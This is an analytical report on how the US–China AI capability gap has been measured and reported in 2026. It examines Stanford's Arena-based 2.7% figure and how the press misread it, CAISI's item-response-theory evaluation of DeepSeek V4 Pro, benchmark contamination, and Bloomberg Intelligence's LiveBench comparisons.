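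The starting point is uncertain. The 2025 edition put the gap in that same month at 23 points, with a Google model on 1,385 and DeepSeek on 1,362. The editions may have used different versions of the leaderboard, since the later one took its scores from a historical export with style control on. The gap grew by either count, but the two starting figures differ by 18 points, almost half of the lead that Stanford HAI reported in 2026.

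Stanford HAI also wrote that American and Chinese models had swapped places at the top several times since early 2025, and its web page introducing the Index, *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), says they "traded the lead multiple times". The chapter's numbers do not support this claim. According to one passage, DeepSeek had surpassed the best American systems by February 2025, but the scores printed a page earlier put it 5 points behind, and the chapter gives no other date on which a Chinese model led.

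The choice of Chinese model was out of date by the time the Index appeared. On 8 April, five days before publication, MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) ranked GLM 5.1 14th, Qwen 3.5 Max Preview 15th and Dola Seed 2.0 Pro 18th. American models still held the first thirteen places.

### How the claim spread

The name of the test was missing from the first day, in the Stanford institute's own summary of the report, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). Under the heading "The Lead Evaporates", Lynch wrote that China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead". The summary gives the 2.7% figure but mentions neither Arena nor rating points, so a reader would naturally take the figure as a measure of overall ability.

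Other outlets described the same number in their own words. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) opened by saying that the gap had "largely closed", which is a little weaker than Stanford's wording. Business Today (2026) added that American policymakers had once counted on the gap as a strategic buffer, which turned a result about chat votes into one about national security. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, written for investors, used "effectively closed" as a section heading. The ratings were about six months old when the official Chinese edition came out in September. That month, 毛 (2026), in *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》*, told readers of a Chinese finance portal that the gap between the countries' top models had narrowed to 2.7%, again without naming the test.

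Some versions changed the meaning of the number as well as the words around it. The news site AlgeriaTech reported a lead of "2.7 percentage points on the Chatbot Arena benchmark". Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, such as 50% and 52.7%, but Arena ratings are not percentages. A reader who took the figure as a difference in win rates would badly underestimate the gap, because Claude's expected win rate is 55.6% and Dola-Seed's is 44.4%, a difference of about 11 percentage points.

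AlgeriaTech then suggested that Algeria take advantage of the convergence by adopting open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. But the model 39 points behind Claude was ByteDance's, which CodeSOTA lists as proprietary. DeepSeek's best model had 1,424 points in the Index, 79 behind Claude, which gives Claude an expected win rate of 61% against it. The advice does not follow from the 2.7% gap, though it may still be sound, since a free model can be well worth using even if it is weaker.

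The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) made a bigger mistake. It reported that the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023", as if these were two readings of one instrument. The older numbers come from the 2025 edition, where they describe the American lead on fixed tests at the end of 2023:

| Test | What it covers | American lead, end of 2023 | American lead, end of 2024 |
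|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU | Expert questions with images | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval | Programming | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

These gaps are in percentage points, because each score is a percentage of questions or tasks, and they are unrelated to Arena. The Next Web also left out the smallest of the four gaps. It moved the date back by half a year, perhaps because Stanford's Arena chart begins in May 2023. It could have made a fair comparison using the last column of the 2025 figures, though that comparison would have ended in 2024.

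The article printed both Arena ratings and the 39-point difference, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem. But it also called model performance "the only metric that arguably matters", and near the end it described the gap as "2.7% and shrinking", although the gap had grown from 0.4% in Stanford's own figures.

United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* placed six companies within 25 points of each other: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI had written that four companies were that close. The first four scored from 1,503 down to 1,481, a span of 22 points. Alibaba scored 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424, so all six span 79 points.

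The mistake is easy to understand, because Stanford's sentence about four companies leads straight into a list of six, all of which it places in the "top tier". But the four companies that were close together are all American, and the university added two Chinese ones. This turned a finding about competition among American companies into evidence that China had caught up, and the university's page goes on to say that the same convergence "shows up starkly" between the two countries. The list also omits ByteDance, whose model was the Chinese one in the 2.7% comparison.

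The claim reached investors less directly. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), a story in Fortune, took its headline from Stanford's summary but restored the name of the test and the 39 points. It also gave the May 2023 gap in points, as more than 300, so readers could compare the two directly. A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies told Fortune that the firm had reduced its exposure to American technology and considered China the big winner. The story doesn't show that the Arena gap influenced this or any other investment decision. The strategist was speaking a month before the Index came out, and gave cheaper shares, wider adoption of AI and plentiful electricity as reasons.

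One of the most careful versions, the Taiwanese news report *美國 AI 投資逾 2859 億美元遙遙領先 中國模型表現差距卻不到 3%* (方, 2026), came out four and a half months later. It explained that the figure came from a public vote on anonymous answers and that 39 points were 2.7% of the Chinese model's score. It warned that this compared two particular models and did not amount to general parity, and that the numbers could not show which country led in chips, robotics, safety or military systems. These explanations took only a few extra sentences and relied on the same source as the other versions. The report still described the gap as having narrowed to 2.7%, though a few lines later it gave a smaller gap for 2025.

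### What the Index got right

Chinese models did catch up a great deal after 2023. That year, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 Arena points, which means it would have won at least 85% of their battles. By March 2026 that share had fallen to about 56%. The starting gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the Chinese model on Stanford's chart in 2023 was ChatGLM-6B, a small model that was probably not China's best. Even so, the choice of models is unlikely to explain all of such a large change.

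The fixed tests also show the gap narrowing. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) had reported a year earlier that the gap between Chinese and American models "closes", and Scientific American, citing the 0.3-point difference on MMLU, reported that the American lead in model quality had disappeared. But the 2025 Index also listed MMLU and HumanEval as saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and so have to score close together. Such scores can hide larger differences. In the 2026 edition, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were 1% apart on MMLU but 9% apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question. Saturation therefore probably explains part of the convergence on the older tests, but the rest is probably real, since a Chinese model still had to reach a near-maximum score.

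A composite index from the research group Epoch AI offers a different kind of support. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This shows that leads have become shorter, but not that China closed the gap, because an American rival can also end an American lead. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, later estimated the Chinese lag directly and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

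This evidence supports the claim that Chinese models were far behind in 2023 and fairly close by early 2025. The evidence that they kept catching up over the following year is much weaker, and on Arena they seem to have fallen slightly further behind.

Stanford HAI was also more careful in the chapter than in its headline. It warned that voters may not prefer the correct answer, and that a model's rank on Arena may partly reflect how well it has adapted to the site. It advised using Arena alongside other evidence of model quality. One of these warnings appears in the list of highlights, directly below the claim that the gap had closed. The trade publication AI News (2026) complained that most coverage had skipped the Index's findings on safety, but also repeated that the performance gap had effectively closed.

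The chapter's other tests give a more varied picture than the 2.7%. The table compares the best American and Chinese models that Stanford HAI charted on five of them in early 2026. These differences are true percentage points:

| Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpFin v2: questions on long credit agreements | Claude Opus 4.6, 67.0% | Kimi K2.5, 68.3% | −1.2 |
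| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | Claude 4.5 Opus, 76.8% | MiniMax M2.5, 75.8% | 1.0 |
| MMMU: expert questions with images | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.2% | Kimi K2.5, 84.3% | 3.9 |
| Finance Agent v1.1: research tasks for a junior analyst | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63.3% | Qwen 3.5 Plus, 54.5% | 8.9 |
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1: building a whole web application | Claude Opus 4.6, 57.6% | GLM 5.1, 31.5% | 26.1 |

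The software-repair result is fairly good evidence of near-parity because every model used the same supporting program, so the scores mostly reflect the models themselves. The web-application result is less clear. The chapter's text gives slightly different scores from its chart. Low scores on this test are also clearly not limited to Chinese models, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked third on Arena, scored only 32.0%, about the same as GLM 5.1.

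On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, no Chinese model appears among the top fifteen entries, which range from 38.5% to 84.6%. The list does not show whether Chinese models scored lower or were not entered.

The gaps tend to be larger where a model has to carry out a long task by itself, though five tests are too few to establish a rule. The choice of task can matter a lot even within one profession. Of the fifteen models charted, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first on the credit agreements, ahead of every American model, and last on the analyst's research tasks.

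## DeepSeek V4 Pro: near the frontier on some tests, eight months behind on others

Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure came from a single test. Developers usually quote many tests when they announce a model, but how good the model looks still depends on which tests they pick. DeepSeek released a preview of its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the model's capability very differently from DeepSeek.

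DeepSeek (2026) reported V4 Pro's results on 22 tests beside those of leading American models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests with scores for both models. It beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17 and tied it on one. Many of the gaps were small. On a test of software repair, for example, V4 Pro scored 80.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. A reader could fairly conclude that V4 Pro was slightly weaker than both models.

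DeepSeek described V4 Pro more modestly in its commentary than in its table. It estimated from the reasoning tests that V4 Pro trailed the best models by about 3 to 6 months, and it called the model "slightly worse" than closed rivals at agent tasks, which take many steps and use tools. The table also omitted Claude Opus 4.7, released eight days earlier, and GPT-5.5, released one day earlier. The newsletter post *Model Drop* reported that V4 Pro trailed both by 3 to 15 points on every test they shared, but its own list showed a gap of only 1 point to GPT-5.5 on one web-search test.

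CAISI (2026) agreed that DeepSeek's figures made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on CAISI's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

### Six close results and three wide gaps

CAISI's table has nine tests. The column on published questions draws on the original evaluation and on descriptions in a later CAISI report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

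| Test | Task | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
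| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

CAISI's results can place V4 Pro near the frontier or well behind it, depending on which tests a reader picks. On the first six tests, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, so anyone who ran only those would put the Chinese model level with the American one or slightly ahead. On the last three, V4 Pro averages 41%, Opus 4.6 averages 56% and GPT-5.5 averages 76%.

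The mathematics and GPQA-Diamond results are close partly because these tests are saturated, meaning the best models score near the maximum. Saturated tests can hide large differences between models. For example, OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 93% on PUMaC, only 3 points below GPT-5.5, but 41% on PortBench, 37 points below. The PUMaC result alone could support a claim that the two models are equal, though few people would call them that.

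Small gaps on such tests may also be noise. CAISI's later report gives standard errors for the same V4 Pro results. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90.4 ± 2.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5. That 5-point gap is about twice its standard error, which makes it borderline evidence of a real difference. On PortBench, the gap was 34 points, more than five times its standard error of about 6. Prompt wording can also change scores by as much as these small gaps. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, its mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the developer's recommended prompt.

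CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored half a point below GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 1.3 points above it on SMT 2025. But it scored 15 points lower on CVE-Bench and 33.5 points lower on Cybench, which both test hacking. CAISI concluded that Kimi was weaker than even older American models at hacking and software tasks. Yet Kimi beat one of those older models, Claude Opus 4, by 5 points on graduate-level science and by 11 to 18 points on the two mathematics tests.

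### When the answers have leaked

Public tests can also be contaminated, meaning that their questions and answers appear in the internet text that developers train models on. A held-out test avoids most contamination because its questions are unpublished. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not released it. It also used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps "semi-private", meaning that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

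The best evidence on contamination concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI created in 2024 and abandoned in February 2026. Its 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a bug and the code as it was before the bug was fixed, and must write its own fix. The fix must pass every one of a set of tests that the model has not seen.

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the models or the test were to blame. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs.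 One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that the description did not request.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, are flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models were already near the highest score they could reach without guessing the hidden requirements or having seen the answers.

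Some models had already been exposed to the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official repairs. Google's model reproduced one repair, with exact line numbers, when given only the problem's ID number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points of the score, more than the 5-point gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro in CAISI's table.

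OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed". DeepSeek still reported it two months after OpenAI's announcement, and CAISI still included it in May. One of the closest results between American and Chinese models in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index also came from this test, so that result is weaker evidence of parity than it looked.

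None of this shows that V4 Pro gained more from leaked answers than its rivals did. OpenAI did not test a DeepSeek model for contamination, and the American models it did test were contaminated. V4 Pro is still close to Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement because it found less contamination there. DeepSeek reports 55.4% for V4 Pro and 57.3% for Opus 4.6.

Contamination also isn't needed to explain the wide gaps, because they appear on public tests too. V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and Kimi K2 Thinking also fell behind on public hacking tests. Most of the tests that separate the models require planning, trying something and recovering from mistakes, or solving an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Measuring how much leaked answers matter would require running the same models on public and private tests that are equally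 hard and involve the same kind of work. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench differ too much for that comparison.

### How CAISI turned nine tests into one score

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing, with AI models in place of students and test tasks in place of exam questions. CAISI used the simplest version, which has one formula:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

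The probability that a model solves a task is p, the model's ability is θ, and the task's difficulty is δ. If ability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. The method estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones not in the table above. Because it estimates difficulty, solving a hard task is evidence of greater ability than solving an easy one.

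This is nearly the same formula as Arena's, with a task in place of the opposing model. The scale is also similar, with a 400-point lead meaning ten times the odds of solving a task. As on Arena, only the differences between scores are meaningful. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 at 999 ± 27, V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46.

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which gives it about 14 times the odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. If the two scores' errors are independent, the margin of error on the gap is about 40 points, and the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

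The same 460 points look very different on easy and hard tasks:

| V4 Pro solves | GPT-5.5 should solve | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 38 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |

Differences between models are hard to see on saturated tests because scores can't exceed 100%. On a test where V4 Pro scores 97%, a rival with 14 times the odds of answering correctly would lead by only about 3 points.

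Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. It should therefore solve 76% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. The margin of error on this gap is also about 40 points, so CAISI's results contradict the claim that the two models are equal, if one accepts its choice of tests. V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, is within the margin of error.

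The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, not to a test's overall percentage. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks on a test 88% of the time and the other half 4% of the time, for an average of 46%. By the formula, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99% and 37% of the time, for an average of 68%. GPT-5.5 would lead by 22 points, but its odds on the whole test would be only about 2.5 times V4 Pro's, because many of the tasks are either easy or nearly impossible for both models.

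V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, with a 5-point lead on OTIS-AIME, even though Opus 4.6 has the higher overall score. This weakens a stronger assumption, that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. If it could, V4 Pro would beat Opus 4.6 on a test only by chance. V4 Pro is probably better at competition mathematics than its overall score suggests, and worse at hacking.

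The margins of ± 28 points are probably too narrow as well. The formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent once the model's ability and the tasks' difficulty are accounted for. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined results for more than 4,000 models on another leaderboard and found that this assumption fails for some test items. For instance, two bugs from the same software project may both be easy for a model that knows that project. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem. Psychologists developed the usual estimation tools for exams with many students, whereas AI evaluations have few models, far more questions, and abilities that may be bunched together.

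### From a score to a number of months

A capability lag is easier to grasp than a 460-point gap. It measures how long ago the leading models first reached the trailing model's current score. CAISI drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The American line was roughly 8 months ahead.

The estimated lag depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If GPT-5 scored the same 800 as V4 Pro, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin of ±28 points on V4 Pro's score would move its lag by about two weeks in either direction. The choice of tests matters far more than this margin. On the six tests where V4 Pro's average is slightly higher than Opus 4.6's, it would be less than three months behind.

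*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a blog post, explains the choices behind estimates of a gap in months. Most estimates look backwards and measure how long ago the leader had the laggard's present score. Forward-looking estimates predict how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present score, and can be quite different. For Moonshot's later model Kimi K3, the post's trend lines gave about 6 months looking backwards and 11 months looking forwards to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Scores also jump when new models arrive, so a laggard's score usually falls between those of two older models, and the evaluator has to choose one of them or draw a line between them.

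The choice of index can matter even more. The post put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and about 5 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the same method for both. It favored the ECI, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, and treated the other index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

The ECI is the best independent check on CAISI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different form of item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark instead of each task. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of 8 months is well within that range.

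Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported a shorter lag. It compared open-weight and closed models from any country and found an average gap of 8 ECI points since January 2026, which it described as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about 7 months. So a gap of 8 points can mean 4, 7 or 8.5 months, depending on how one converts it to time.

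Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data when it came out in April 2026. That was higher than the score of one leading model, GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025), but lower than that of another, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than 8 months behind GPT-5 and 5 months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

All these estimates use public release dates. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release finished models, the true lag is longer than estimated.

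### Objections to CAISI's verdict

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government has an interest in showing that American models are ahead. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought that V4 Pro was probably tuned to public tests, but also offered a less charitable reading, that an American agency had found American models best on tests nobody else could run. The commenter added that an evaluator can bias the results without faking anything, by checking for faults more carefully when some models do badly than when others do. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

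This is a serious objection, particularly for PortBench, because outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are fair or whether its hidden tests reject correct programs, as SWE-bench Verified's did. If CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them and the test would lose its main advantage. CAISI has promised a fuller description, which would help, and it could also let a neutral body inspect the tasks privately. The objection applies less to ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a private foundation, and does not apply to CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

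CAISI's way of running the models could also slightly favour American ones. In its July evaluation, it queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so its private questions passed through outside companies' systems only when it tested American models. Those models would gain an advantage if a company trained on the questions, but nobody has shown that any did.

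The weighting of the tests had a large effect. CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, so the abstract puzzles, with one test in the table, counted as much as mathematics, with three. Among the nine tests in the table, the three on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the weight. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 14 percentage points in a plain average of the nine and by 20 in an average by domain. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention because it keeps three similar mathematics tests from counting three times, but it doesn't suit every use. A tutoring company, for example, would have little reason to give hacking a fifth of the weight.

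Against the charge that it picked convenient tests, CAISI says it committed to the suite before seeing the results. If so, it could not have dropped a test because V4 Pro did well on it, while a developer can leave bad results out of its own table. But CAISI's suite could still be one-sided. DeepSeek's table includes two tests of factual recall, one of them in Chinese, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 12 and 8 points. CAISI's table has no similar tests.

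CAISI also gave every model the same supporting program and token budget for agent tasks, so that no developer could gain an advantage by giving its own model better tools. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens per task for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. V4 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 80.6% in DeepSeek's table to 74% in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 80.8% to 79%. DeepSeek may have inflated V4 Pro's score by using a program designed to suit the model, or CAISI's setup may have held the model back.

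To rule out faults in how it ran V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, getting 90% against DeepSeek's 90.1%. The close match makes a badly installed model unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the agent tests, because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice and does not show whether the model can use CAISI's tools properly over hundreds of steps.

The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts on different models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A buyer with a fixed budget could therefore let V4 Pro try a task more than 40 times for the price of one attempt by Opus. The extra attempts help only if the buyer can tell which one succeeded,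 for example by running tests on a program.

CAISI's cost comparison excluded American models that cost significantly more per token than V4 Pro or did significantly worse on public tests, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on 5 of 7 tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This comparison is sensible for someone choosing between two models of similar overall ability, but DeepSeek had compared V4 Pro with much more expensive models, and V4 Pro came close to them on many of DeepSeek's tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) spent $1,071 running its index on V4 Pro and $4,811 on Claude Opus 4.7. The 190 million output tokens V4 Pro used partly offset its low price per token, and the same run cost only $71 with DeepSeek's previous model.

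CAISI reported results that favoured V4 Pro, including its lower costs and the tests on which it beat Opus 4.6. This is evidence against deliberate bias, but not against the subtler kind that the Hacker News commenter described.

### Later estimates

UK AISI's results offer a partial check from outside the United States, though Britain is a close American ally. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which requires many steps in sequence, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its setup slightly understates what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get the most out of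 them.

UK AISI's overall estimate was that the best open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months. The estimate covered only hacking, and UK AISI warned readers not to extend it to other abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentioned hacking in its first sentence but not in its headline. Its second sentence gave 4 to 7 months as the gap between open and closed models, without limiting the figure to hacking.

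The Hacker News headline made a different mistake by presenting the lag as growing. CAISI had described a fairly steady lag of about 8 months, and *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a reader's notes on CAISI's chart, says the two trend lines have similar slopes. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Some of that apparent progress may come from changes in CAISI's mix of tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had one of its worst results, and added a second hacking test, for which it had no V4 Pro score. On the eight tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 usually led V4 Pro by a point or two. It trailed by 2 points on PortBench and led by 7 on the hacking challenges, though CAISI had tried V4 Pro on only a subset of those challenges and estimated the rest. These results alone would hardly suggest that GLM-5.2 was a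 match for a much newer American model.

CAISI's score for V4 Pro also applies only to the April preview. SemiAnalysis dates the official version to 13 August. Such updates can change a model a great deal. According to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an update at the end of July raised the smaller V4 Flash from 40 to 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, above the larger V4 Pro's 44.

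## Bloomberg Intelligence and the betting markets: rankings as financial data

CAISI publishes a full evaluation every few months, but investors want figures more often. In 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave them the percentage by which the best American models outscored the best Chinese ones. The figures became public through news stories about two notes by its analyst Robert Lea, one in July and one on 5 October.

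| Period | American lead | Note |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 months before June 2026 | 10–15% on average | July |
| Early 2026 | 15% | October |
| May 2026 | 9% | July and October |
| June 2026 | 6% | July |
| After DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 3% | October |

An average is a single number, so "10–15%" presumably means that the gap varied within that range. The October stories start from 15%, the top of the range, and omit June's 6%, which makes the fall look steeper and more sudden than in the full series.

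### The two scores behind the 3%

The October figure can be reconstructed from scores on LiveBench, a headline benchmark with a public leaderboard. *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026), a Spanish news-agency story on the Cuban site 14ymedio, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 83.4 and V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of either score.

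The earlier figures are harder to check. The July stories mention LiveBench but don't say outright that the 6%, 9% and 10–15% figures come from it, and they don't give the underlying scores. It is also unclear whether Bloomberg Intelligence always compared the single best model from each country, and on which day of the month it made the comparison.

LiveBench is a reasonable test to choose. *LiveBench* (2024) describes questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis, many of them drawn from recent competitions, papers and datasets. Every question has an objective answer that a computer can check, so scoring doesn't rely on voters or another AI model. The paper also reports that all the tasks were in English and that some families of models do better with certain styles of prompt. Both limits could matter in a comparison between countries.

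Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a true zero, so a percentage difference between scores is meaningful, but its size depends on whether one counts points earned or points lost. DeepSeek's model earned 3% fewer points than Anthropic's but lost 14% more (18.9 against 16.6). A company that pays people to find and fix a model's mistakes would probably care more about the difference in points lost.

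The average can also hide a large weakness. Aigazine, a small news site, reports that an earlier leader, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 94.5 in mathematics, close to the maximum, but only 63.3 in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming job over many steps. If LiveBench weighted seven categories equally, a model could tie with the leader in six, trail by 16 points in agentic coding and still be only 2.3 points behind overall. CAISI found roughly this pattern in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. None of the October stories gives V4.1 Flash's scores by category.

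### A series built on changing questions

LiveBench replaces its questions to stop developers from training on them. UKGovernmentBEIS's *LiveBench*, the documentation for a version that runs in the British government's testing software, says that the whole set changes every six months and that the newest questions stay private at first. Epoch AI notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks, which makes scores within that release comparable. Scores from different releases are harder to compare because the questions have changed.

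This is a problem for a series that runs from mid-2025 to September 2026. Aigazine reported a complete overhaul of the test over the holidays at the end of 2025, and on a six-month schedule another refresh would have followed in mid-2026. The gap between first and second place fell from 1.04 points in a copy of the leaderboard from 23 December 2025 to 0.57 points in Aigazine's report on the new version, though the two versions may not have had the same models on top. The news stories mention no adjustment for changes to the test.

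The narrowing is probably not just an effect of scores approaching 100. If the 15% gap of early 2026 was measured from Claude Opus 4.5's overall score of 76.2, a Chinese model 15% behind would have scored 64.8 and missed 48% more points than the leader, compared with 14% more in September. So the gap shrank a lot on this measure too. Either Chinese models caught up on questions like LiveBench's or the newer questions suited them better, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

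How firm a 2.3-point lead is depends on the individual tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the December copy of LiveBench, which had 21 tasks, and compared every pair among the top 20 models. A standard statistical test on the task scores found a significant difference in only 49% of the 190 pairs. Oh also called a lead fragile if it failed any of three checks:

- The leader wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
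- Its average lead is more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences.
- Reversing the order takes the removal of more than a fifth of the tasks.

By this standard, 44% of the comparisons were fragile. Oh's thresholds are fairly lenient, and LiveBench did better than most of the ten leaderboards in the study.

Fable 5.1's lead over V4.1 Flash may have been real. Oh found that even a narrow lead can be reliable if the model wins consistently across tasks, and that a wide lead can disappear if it depends on a few tasks. Anyone with both models' task scores could run Oh's checks in a few minutes.

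### How the 3% spread

Lea also judged that DeepSeek's model was now comparable to the leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Chinese companies would gain market share. He warned that such rankings change and that a high ranking does not guarantee revenue.

The first Chinese report, *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), kept all of this. Its headline used the word for benchmark scores, and the article gave both LiveBench scores, repeated Lea's warnings and pointed out that only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. The best of them, V4.1 Flash, was sixth. The report's one mistake was to liken LiveBench to a measure of human intelligence. A LiveBench score shows how many of the available points a model earned, not where it falls within a population, as an IQ score does for a person.

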